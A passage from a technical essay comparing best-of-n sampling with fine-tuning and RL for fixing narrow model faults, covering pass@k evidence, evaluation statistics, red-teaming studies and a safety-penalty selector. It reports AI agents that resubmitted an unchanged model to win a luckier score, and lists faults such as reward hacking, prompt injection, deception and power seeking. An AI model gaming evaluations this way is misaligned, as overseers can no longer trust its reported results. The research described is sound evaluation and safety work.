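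The generator in this test had also been through two passes of SFT, so it was not an unchanged model. Training was deliberately stopped there because more of it kept improving single answers but sharply reduced the share of problems that at least one of 100 samples solved. Even with the verifier, accuracy began to decline beyond 400 samples, an early example of over-optimisation.

Later work on the same problems improved accuracy by combining the two methods. In *TinyGSM* (2023), fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on synthetic solutions raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a verifier raised accuracy to 81.5%.

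### Does RL add abilities?

SFT on examples from other sources can teach a model to give replies it has never written. Researchers disagree about whether RL can do the same. If RL only makes existing good replies more likely, it can do little for prompts where best-of-n fails to find a good reply. Most of the evidence on this question comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

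The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. This is also the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect selector. If RL raises the chance that a single sample solves a problem from 0.05 to 0.8, the trained model does much better with one sample, but with 100 samples both models succeed more than 99% of the time. A model that has only become more likely to write solutions it could already produce should therefore lose its lead as k grows, while one with new abilities should keep it.

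Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that across several model families and tests, RL-trained models solved more problems than the original models when given only a few samples per problem, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 samples than its RL-trained version. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples, steadily fell. The original models could solve nearly all the problems that their RL-trained versions could.

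For all six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, the original model's pass@256 on problems similar to the training set was more than 40 points higher than the RL model's single-sample accuracy. Best-of-n with 256 samples and a perfect selector would therefore have beaten RL, though using far more compute per prompt. By contrast, a model trained by SFT on a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@k than its original at every k they tested, which fits the view that outside examples can add something new.

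### What success within k samples can show

Failing to find a good reply does not prove that none exists. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its chance of producing a good reply on each try is probably below about 1.2%, but it could be 0.5% or one in a billion. Whether sampling or training can find good replies depends on how common they are.

A success may also be a lucky guess. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) raises this objection to the work of Yue and colleagues. It proposes counting a correct answer as a success only if another language model judges the reasoning correct too, because original models often reach right answers through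 faulty reasoning.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of lucky guesses and read some of the solutions. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the original model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning, as did five of six on AIME. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though the hand-checked samples are small.

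Guessing would be a much bigger problem in a test for sycophancy. A reply either goes along with the user's claim or rejects it, so a model that chose at random would have a 99.9% chance of rejecting a false claim at least once in ten samples. To show that a model can correct the user, the test would also have to check the model's explanation.

### Evidence that RL can reach further

Some experiments start from tasks where the original model almost never succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the original model solved none of the programming puzzles within 128 samples, yet RL taught it to solve them. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a model that reads images stayed near 0% on mazes of five or more steps, however many samples it drew. RL raised the maze length it could handle from two steps to about six, and its success rate on mazes with two turns rose to about 10%.

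These cases are good evidence against the strong claim that RL can never go beyond what the original model does in practice. They don't show that it usually does, because the puzzles are synthetic and the programming experiment relied on partial credit to get started.

After ordinary RL on mathematics, a model seems to solve few problems that it could not already solve with repeated sampling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. The paper also found that much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, although 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when format was scored leniently.

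Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published RL models with the models they started from and divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more reliably, and solving problems that the original got wrong in all eight tries. After subtracting cases where the original succeeded and the RL model failed, the last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Even a model with a coverage of 0.1 fails all eight tries 43% of the time, so Yang sampled again or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and confirmed only 3.5% of these gains. However, all 20 starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, which may have left RL less to add.

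RL may do more than exaggerate the original model's preferences. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy RL had raised from 10.0% to 19.3%. A sampling method that favours whole solutions to which the original model already assigns high probability gave no consistent improvement on these problems. But accuracy reached 18.4% when the original model wrote the solutions and the RL model replaced its next token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

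The original model could evidently write most of a good solution but made a few bad choices. A narrow failure may depend on even fewer tokens, such as whether a reply opens with "Yes" or "Actually". The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model, so Zhang and colleagues got nearly all of the accuracy gain while losing less variety. The system has to run both models at every token, so it is more useful for research than for a product.

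### Adding a few outside examples

When RL stalls because every sample fails, a few good examples may be enough to restart it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first drew 256 samples per problem to find the limit of a model's ability. They chose ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve, and ran SFT on a stronger model's solutions to these 20. They then ran RL on a wider range of problems, and repeated the cycle three times.

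Across five models, this raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the original models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. The result partly supports both sides of the dispute, because RL did not help the models solve more problems on its own but did with a little outside help.

The same recipe might work for the prompts in the running example that always get a faulty reply, if the model knows the facts but gives in under pressure. If it has learned the facts wrongly, 20 examples would correct only about 20 facts.

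## How the gains are measured

### Headroom closed

A raw gain in score is hard to compare between tests, because a test on which the original model scores 0.9 leaves room for a gain of only 0.1. Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents corrected ten faults in small models, therefore report the headroom closed, the share of the gap to a perfect score that a correction removes:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

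Headroom closed is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for no change and negative if the correction made the fault worse. When the score is the share of clean replies, headroom closed is 1 minus the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one. In the running example, best-of-16 with a perfect selector lowers the failure rate from 33% to 5.4%, which closes 0.84 of the headroom.

Dividing by a small headroom magnifies noise. On a test with 200 questions, a score of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.035, or 7% of the headroom. A score of 0.9 has a smaller standard error, 0.021, but that is 21% of the headroom. Chen and colleagues accepted only tests on which the original model scored below 0.9.

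They also used several tests for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. Suppose a correction closes 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1 of the headroom on three sycophancy tests. The arithmetic mean is 0.32, but the geometric mean, the cube root of 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.1, is 0.25. A correction that closed 0.32 on every test would get 0.32 either way. Because the geometric mean responds to ratios, closing another 0.1 on the weakest test doubles that test's result and raises the mean to 0.31, while another 0.1 on the strongest test raises it only to 0.26. If any test shows no improvement, the overall score is zero.

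This rule is sensible for a narrow failure, because a model that improves on only one test may have learned that test's format. But one unlucky result on a small test can hide real progress on the others.

### Estimating best-of-n from stored replies

A developer can use one set of stored replies to estimate how the failure rate changes with n, without rerunning best-of-n for each n. An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions by browsing the web, gives the estimator. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains it in plainer terms.

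The developer draws N replies to a prompt and sorts them by the selector's score, from rank 1 (lowest) to rank N (highest). Now consider every possible set of n of these replies. The reply with rank i wins in the sets where all the other members rank below it, so its share of wins is

(i − 1 choose n − 1) / (N choose n),

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The estimate for best-of-n is the average true quality of the stored replies, weighted by these shares. With four stored replies and n = 2, there are six pairs, and the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If the replies with ranks 2 and 4 are clean, best-of-2 returns a clean reply an estimated 67% of the time.

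The same replies can be used for every n up to N, and Gao and colleagues used this method for their over-optimisation curves. It can also reduce grading. With 100 stored replies and n = 16, the top 20 have 98% of the weight, so people can skip most of the rest. But when n is close to N, only a few replies have much weight, and the estimate for a single prompt is very noisy. Neighbouring points on the curve also share most of their data, so the curve can look smooth even when it is inaccurate.

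For a perfect selector, the estimator only needs the number of clean replies, m. Best-of-n fails if all n replies come from the N − m faulty ones, so the estimated success rate is

1 − (N − m choose n) / (N choose n).

With 20 stored replies, 2 of them clean, and n = 5, the estimated success rate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 0.45. Estimating coverage as 2/20 and calculating 1 − 0.9⁵ gives 0.41. That method gives results that are too low on average because the success rate rises more and more slowly as coverage increases, so overestimating coverage raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

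### Grading with an independent judge

A developer cannot use the selector's scores to tell whether best-of-n worked, because best-of-n returns whatever the selector scores highest. In the earlier example with persuasive sycophantic replies, the returned reply has an average score of 0.69 and a failure rate of 20% with one sample, 0.80 and 3.7% with three, and 0.98 and 92% with 256. A developer who looked only at the scores would choose 256 samples, the setting with the most failures. The same problem affects a model trained on the selector's scores, so measuring either remedy requires a judge whose errors differ from the selector's.

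An independent judge makes mistakes too. If the true failure rate is p, the judge reports

(share of faulty replies it catches) · p + (share of clean replies it flags) · (1 − p).

Suppose a judge catches 90% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In the running example, the measured fault rate for the original model is 33.1%, which is almost exactly the true rate. For best-of-16, the measured rate is 9.6%, but the true rate is 5.4%. The headroom closed therefore appears to be 0.71 instead of 0.84. As faults become rarer, false alarms make up more of the measured rate, so a good correction looks worse than it is. Developers can have people label a sample of replies, estimate the judge's two error rates, and calculate the true fault rate. The sample should include replies from both the original and the corrected system, since the judge may be less accurate on one of them.

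### The luckiest of many runs

A developer who trains many versions of a model and reports the best one is also selecting from n candidates with a noisy score. Suppose 150 training runs all leave the model exactly as good as before, with a true score of 0.7 on a test of 200 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of 0.032. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the highest of 150 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. The best run would therefore score about

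0.7 + 2.65 × 0.032 = 0.786,

and would appear to close 29% of the headroom without any real improvement. Even with ten runs, the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the apparent gain is 17%.

If the runs' true scores differ, part of the winning run's lead is real, and the same is true of the reply chosen by best-of-n. When true scores vary as much as the noise does, about half of the lead is real.

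Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own results, since each reported correction is the best of roughly 150. Some of their AI agents exploited it by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. Testing the winner again on new questions removes the bias, because luck on the first test gives it no advantage on the second. Best-of-n needs the same retest if the developer used the original test to choose n, the selector or the threshold.

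### Prompts that should not trigger the correction

A test containing only prompts that trigger the failure cannot detect over-correction, such as contradicting users who are right. The harm from over-correction depends on how common those prompts are.

Suppose 5% of the claims that users make are false. A correction lowers the rate of wrongful agreement from 33% to 5%, but raises the rate of wrongful contradiction from 1% to 4%. Per 1,000 claims, the errors are:

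| | Agrees with a false claim | Contradicts a true claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.5 | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| Corrected model | 2.5 | 38.0 | 40.5 |

The correction closes 85% of the headroom on false claims but increases the total number of errors by more than half. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, so a developer needs to report both error rates and the mix of prompts in real use.

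### Why KL divergence is a poor basis for comparison

Papers often plot quality against KL divergence from the original model, as if a given amount of divergence meant the same thing for every method. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, because much of it may be unrelated to quality.

On the easy prompts in the running example, removing every faulty reply and changing nothing else produces a KL divergence of only 0.22 nats from the original model. If fine-tuning made the model open every reply with a greeting it previously used once in 1,000 replies, that change alone would produce a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, without affecting the fault. For long replies, best-of-n would need about 2,700 samples to reach the same divergence.

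In OpenAI's experiments on tasks such as summarisation, RL typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n needs roughly 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. A plot with both methods on the same axis may therefore compare an ordinary training run with a sample count that nobody would use.

Since the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator based on ε, the original model's probability of writing the reply that best-of-n returned. Let a = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that n draws include that reply at least once. The estimate is

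a · log(a/ε) + (1 − a) · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n],

averaged over many returned replies. For a long reply, ε and a are almost zero, which leaves the usual formula. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, it gives the correct 0.69 nats for n = 16. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average is never below the true divergence. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests agree with it.

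### Rare faults

If a test finds no failures in N independent trials, the true failure rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N.

Zero failures in 300 trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Lowering this bound to one in a million takes about 3 million trials. The bound applies only to the prompts that the trials represent. Drawing 300 replies to one prompt gives a bound for that prompt, while drawing one reply to each of 300 random prompts gives a bound for the average failure rate across prompts.

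Comparing two low failure rates is even harder. If a correction lowers the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a test with 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of finding no failures even in the original model.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it uses only one reply per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 looked almost equally safe, giving harmful replies to 1.6% and 1.0% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, the share with at least one harmful reply was 63.9% for Qwen and 27.1% for Phi-4. These figures are very sensitive to the judge, because one that wrongly flagged, on average, one clean reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm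 on 63% of requests.

Drawing 10,000 replies per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw replies from a second model, q, which has the fault much more often, and correct for the difference. With k replies yᵢ from q, the estimated fault probability is

(1/k) · Σ [π(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] · h(yᵢ),

where π is the model under test and h is 1 for a faulty reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose a fault has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under π and 1/2 under q. Drawing 500 replies from π would usually find none, but 500 from q would contain about 250. If each is 5,000 times less likely under π than under q, it counts as 0.0002 of a fault, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

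The researchers make q by steering the original model's activations towards the fault, using the average difference between its activations on faulty and clean examples. Too much steering produces replies the original model would hardly ever write, and the importance weights then vary so much that the estimate becomes noisy. They therefore mix q's next-token probabilities with the original's, or use q for only the first few tokens and the original model for the rest, and search for the settings that should give the least variable estimates.

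Importance sampling matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy and unsupported claims in two small models, and helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer. The tests used only 20 prompts for each fault, all chosen to elicit it. The method requires access to the model's weights for steering, and a limited sample can miss kinds of fault that the steered model rarely produces.

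Changing the wording of a prompt can matter more than drawing extra replies. The estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but in plain sampling the highest-risk rewordings did produce harmful replies after fewer draws.

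A developer can estimate the fault probability of many prompts and use the estimates to predict the worst case in a larger set. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose fault probability is at most τ, the chance that n new prompts include one above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of prompts have a fault probability above 0.1, then 300 new prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one. This prediction worked well for Angell and colleagues, but they split a pool of rewordings at random, so most of the "new" prompts probably had close relatives among those used for the prediction.

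Another method searches for rare prompts instead of rare replies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep those that draw the most severe replies, change them slightly and repeat with a stricter threshold. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and after two rounds 30% of the prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method needs no access to the weights and took as few as 200 replies, but it requires a severity score that rises gradually. They tested it on overlong and repetitive replies, using prompts assembled from random tokens, and warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

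### Held-out tests and multi-turn audits

A held-out test should cover the same fault in a different setting. Chen and colleagues required their held-out tests to share an underlying mechanism with the tests whose scores the agents were trying to improve, but to differ in domain, scenario or format. A model that lies under pressure and one that lies because it was told to may need different corrections, so failing to fix one is weak evidence about whether a correction for the other generalised. For sycophancy, their agents worked with tests of single answers and feedback, and the held-out test used false premises and repeated pushback.

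Chen and colleagues used held-out scores to pick one correction per fault from the leading candidates for further testing. The test was no longer held out once it had informed that choice, so they then relied on Petri, an automated audit that had played no part in the selection. In Petri, one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10.

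Scoring each conversation by its worst moment gives longer conversations more chances to fail. A model with an independent 10% chance of giving in on each turn gives in at least once in 41% of five-turn conversations, so audits are comparable only when their conversations are the same length. Real turns are not independent, since a model that has just agreed with a false claim may go on to defend it, which single-turn tests cannot measure. Petri's scenarios are new each time, so they are hard to train for, but the same Claude model served as both auditor and judge here, so any kind of failure that it neither provokes nor recognises would not appear in the results.

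### Capability checks

Developers usually test general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following before and after a correction to find out whether it has damaged other abilities. The number of questions limits how small a loss these tests can detect. Chen and colleagues used 200 to 300 questions for each ability and rejected a correction only if the corrected model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 questions and a score of 0.7, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a correction could lower the score by up to 12 or 13 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues give a similar figure and say that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that abilities are unchanged. For five of the ten faults, corrections passed despite lowering instruction-following scores by 9.5 to 12 points.

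Detecting a 3-point loss with this rule would take about 3,600 questions. Comparing the two models question by question requires fewer. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the corrected model newly fails 25 and newly passes 5. The interval rule would not detect this net loss of 10 points. But if the correction had no effect on ability, the 30 changed results should split about evenly, and a 25-to-5 split would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

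### Comparing methods at a fixed goal

Two fine-tuning methods are hard to compare if one has trained the model further than the other. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should set a goal for the task being taught, choose each method's settings to meet it, and only then compare safety. They note that the published tests of two widely cited methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning differ in training settings, harmful questions and judges.

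SafeLoRA adjusts the weight changes from ordinary LoRA after training to keep them in line with the model's earlier safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives, in per cent, task accuracy and the share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier judged unsafe.

| Version | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: unsafe | Science: accuracy | Science: unsafe |
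|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9 | 5.1 | 48.1 | 5.1 |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.5 | 6.9 | 74.1 | 3.6 |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7 | 2.5 | 67.7 | 3.3 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8 | 3.2 | 69.9 | 6.7 |

In mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA version had learned very little, so its low unsafe rate is unimpressive. The most accurate version is a fairer comparison, and it had half LoRA's unsafe rate with almost the same accuracy. In science, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was both less accurate and less safe than LoRA.

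The choice of test and judge also changed the conclusions. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. A small Qwen model's rate of unsafe replies rose from 27% to 49% after training on multiple-choice science questions, but models trained on this task often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the classifier labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always measuring coherence too, for example by calculating how improbable the text is under another language model.

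A developer can compare best-of-n with fine-tuning by adjusting n and the amount of training until both systems have the same failure rate on a held-out test, then comparing their side effects and costs. Otherwise, the result may mostly reflect the choice of n and the amount of training.

### When training becomes cheaper

Quality comparisons often leave out how much compute each method uses. OpenAI reports that best-of-64 outperformed RL in WebGPT, but adds that this may be partly because the best-of-64 system could visit many more websites.

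Let g be the cost of generating one reply, s the cost of scoring it, and C the cost of training. Best-of-n costs n(g + s) per query and a fine-tuned model costs g, so training pays for itself after

C / ((n − 1)g + n·s) queries.

With C = $3,000, g = $0.002, s = $0.0005 and n = 16, best-of-n costs an extra $0.038 per query and the break-even point is about 79,000 queries, or 79 days at 1,000 queries a day. With n = 4, the extra cost falls to $0.008 and the break-even point rises to 375,000 queries. If the system draws replies one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one, averaging about 2.5 draws as in the earlier example, the break-even point is about 700,000 queries.

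C should include the cost of the data, the tests and every unsuccessful run. A developer who trains 150 versions to get one that works pays for all 150, and may have to pay again when a new version of the original model comes out. Best-of-n can also have starting costs. If the selector in the first example cost $2,000 to build, training would need to recover only the $1,000 difference, which would take about 26,000 queries.

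## Experiments on specific failures

A fair comparison of best-of-n with fine-tuning uses the same starting model and scorer for both methods and tests them for the same fault. OpenAI's WebGPT comparison of best-of-64 with RL allowed the two methods to visit different numbers of websites and did not focus on one fault. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a fair comparison.

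### Harmful replies under attack

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who held conversations with an AI assistant and tried to get harmful replies out of it. The software assigned each worker to one of four kinds of model at random, without saying which:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation in its prompt;
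- the same model with 14 example conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant;
- best-of-16 sampling from this prompted model;
- a model trained by RL, starting from the prompted model.

Each kind of model came in three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The same type of reward model chose among the 16 replies and supplied the reward for RL. Its training data on harm came from earlier attacks on the largest prompted model, in which workers marked the more harmful of two replies.

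Best-of-16 was the hardest to attack at every size. The RL models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds showed no trend with size. The 14 examples alone gave no significant protection over the plain model. But Ganguli and colleagues observed that best-of-16 tended to avoid harm by being evasive, even though they had trained the reward model on helpfulness as well as harmlessness to discourage this. A selector for sycophancy could have the same weakness and select a reply that changes the subject over one that tells the user the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon.

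Best-of-16 came out ahead even though the design put it at a disadvantage. Workers saw two replies at every turn, and for best-of-16 these were the two highest-scoring samples. Suppose a prompt has a coverage of 0.2 and the selector is perfect. Ordinary best-of-16 then returns a faulty reply 2.8% of the time, but at least one of the top two is faulty 14% of the time. An RL model that fails on 2.8% of single replies would give at least one faulty reply in a pair only 5.5% of the time.

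Other details make the result less certain. The main measure was the lowest harmlessness score in each conversation, given by the same kind of reward model that had selected the best-of-16 replies and trained the RL model. The scores are therefore too high for both corrected versions, probably by different amounts. The reward model had also learned to judge replies from the prompted model, and best-of-16 chose among such replies, while RL moved away from them. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so there is less independent evidence than the number of conversations suggests (1,273 for the largest best-of-16 model and 3,081 for the largest RL model). Ganguli and colleagues tested only n = 16.

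### Best-of-n with a penalty for harm

If a selector values harmlessness too much, it favours evasive replies, and if it values helpfulness too much, it lets harmful ones through. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, propose a way to set the balance. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a separate cost model c for harm, and returns the reply with the highest value of

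r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y).

The following invented scores show what the penalty λ does.

| Reply to a risky request | Helpfulness r | Harm c | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Useful answer without them | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With no penalty, the dangerous answer wins. A moderate penalty selects the useful one, and a large penalty selects the refusal.

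To choose λ, the developer sets a limit τ on the average cost and draws replies to a set of calibration prompts. LARA gives each stored reply a weight of

w = exp( (r − λc)/β ),

which turns the original model's distribution into the optimum of KL-penalised RL with r − λc as the reward. The weighted average cost can only fall or stay the same as λ rises, because its derivative is −1/β times the variance of the cost. A binary search therefore quickly finds the smallest λ that meets the limit.

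Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 replies each. They then repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of the calibration data and, to be cautious, chose a λ near the top of the resulting range. The repeated searches took about two minutes in total.

The paper claims an exact correspondence between this λ and the cost limit for best-of-n, which is too strong. The search is exact for the weighted distribution, and best-of-20 only approximates it. In practice the approximation worked well. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, best-of-20 met every limit that the method could satisfy:

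| Limit on average cost | Penalty λ | Average cost with best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | |

Lower costs mean less harm. Near the bottom of the table, a huge increase in the penalty reduces the cost very little, because a selector with λ = 17 already gives helpfulness almost no weight. No penalty could meet the last limit, because the original model too rarely writes replies that are harmless enough.

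These costs are hard to interpret on their own because the cost model learned from comparisons, so only differences between its scores are meaningful. For example, the researchers used a limit of −4 for Llama but 0.8 for a Qwen model of similar size. Going from no penalty to λ = 0.61 lowered Llama's average cost by 0.63. For two replies to the same prompt, a difference of that size means about a 65% chance that a judge would call the lower-cost one less harmful. An average can also stay within its limit while a few replies are very harmful.

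For a narrow failure, a developer could set c to 1 for a faulty reply and 0 for a clean one. The average of c is then the failure rate, and the same search applies. In the running example, no λ could bring the failure rate below 5%, because some prompts always produce faulty replies.

### LARA against three trained models

Chittepu and colleagues compared three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B with best-of-20 sampling that used LARA. The first version was trained only with SFT on general instructions, and best-of-20 sampled its replies from this model. The second was trained with Safe-RLHF, which uses RL to raise the reward while keeping the average cost below the same limit. The third was trained with SafeDPO, which builds the safety requirement into the preference pairs and then applies DPO.

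All of them answered 1,024 test prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The researchers scored the replies with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and separately with GPT-4o-mini, which rated both on a scale of 1 to 10. The paper plots the scores, and the table gives its main conclusions for Llama.

| | Judged by the 7-billion-parameter models | Judged by GPT-4o-mini |
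|---|---|---|
| Best overall trade-off | Safe-RLHF | Safe-RLHF |
| Best-of-20 with LARA against SafeDPO | More helpful, with competitive harmlessness | About the same |
| Best-of-20 with no penalty | Very harmful | Little different from LARA |
| Best-of-20 with λ = 2 | Less helpful, hardly less harmful | Little different from LARA |
| Correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings | 0.13 | 0.73 |

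Both judges rank Safe-RLHF first, but their results conflict on whether the penalty, the paper's contribution, made any difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the conflict to GPT-4o-mini, which seems to judge overall quality instead of assessing helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Such a judge would miss a trade-off between the two, so the researchers recommend relying on the pair of models.

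This explanation is plausible, but the correlation does not establish it, because ratings would also correlate if some of the systems really were better on both counts. The pair of models also has a weakness, in that it may well share some errors with LARA's reward and cost models. The pair comes from the group behind Safe-RLHF and the BeaverTails data, and LARA's models were trained on BeaverTails too. Human labels on a few hundred of the replies would help settle which judge is more accurate.

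The experiment also included three methods that use a scorer to steer every token as the model writes. The two models rated replies from all three methods as less helpful, but also less harmful, than those from the model with SFT alone. One of the methods, ARGS, scores unfinished replies with a reward model trained only on finished ones. The strongest, CD-Q, trains a network to predict the final score from an unfinished reply. Its better result supports the earlier point that selecting by block needs a scorer suited to partial text.

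Chittepu and colleagues emphasise that LARA needs no change to the language model's weights, but they had to train the reward and cost models on two A100 GPUs. They also used two A100s to train SafeDPO, which needs no reward or cost model. Best-of-20 then requires 20 replies and 40 scores for every user prompt.

### What the comparisons leave unmatched

| | Ganguli and colleagues | Chittepu and colleagues |
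|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Same prompted model | Same model after SFT |
| Training signal and selector | Same type of reward model | Reward and cost models for best-of-20 and Safe-RLHF, preference pairs for SafeDPO |
| Test prompts | Workers wrote their own, so they differed | Same 1,024 prompts |
| Compute | Not equal | Not equal |
| Fault | Harmful replies of all kinds | Harmful replies of all kinds |

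Best-of-n did better than RL in the first study and worse in the second. The studies differ in model, selector, judge and year, so there is no way to tell which difference caused the opposite results.

Harmfulness is much broader than a narrow failure, and a model can nearly always avoid it by refusing. Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy with both best-of-n and RL, but from different starting models. Cobbe and colleagues used the same mathematics problems for a verifier and for SFT, but the model's errors came partly from a lack of ability. None of these experiments compares the two methods on a single narrow failure with the same starting model, scorer, compute and test.

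### Ten faults corrected by training

The evidence on training alone is much better. Chen and colleagues used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeatedly training new versions and reading each other's results. The agents had to submit a set of weights, which ruled out best-of-n with a separate selector, and they could not use replies written by a larger model.

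| Fault | What the model does | Model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States what it "knows" to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
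| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

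Each figure is the best result from between 44 and 221 attempts, so all are somewhat too high. Their order is only a rough guide to which faults are hard to fix, because the models and tests differ.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed 30 corrections for seven of the faults. The agents' best result was higher than the researchers' on all seven. On sycophancy, the best human proposal closed 12% of the headroom. But the researchers had at most eight hours per idea and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents revised theirs dozens of times.

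### How the agents built the corrections

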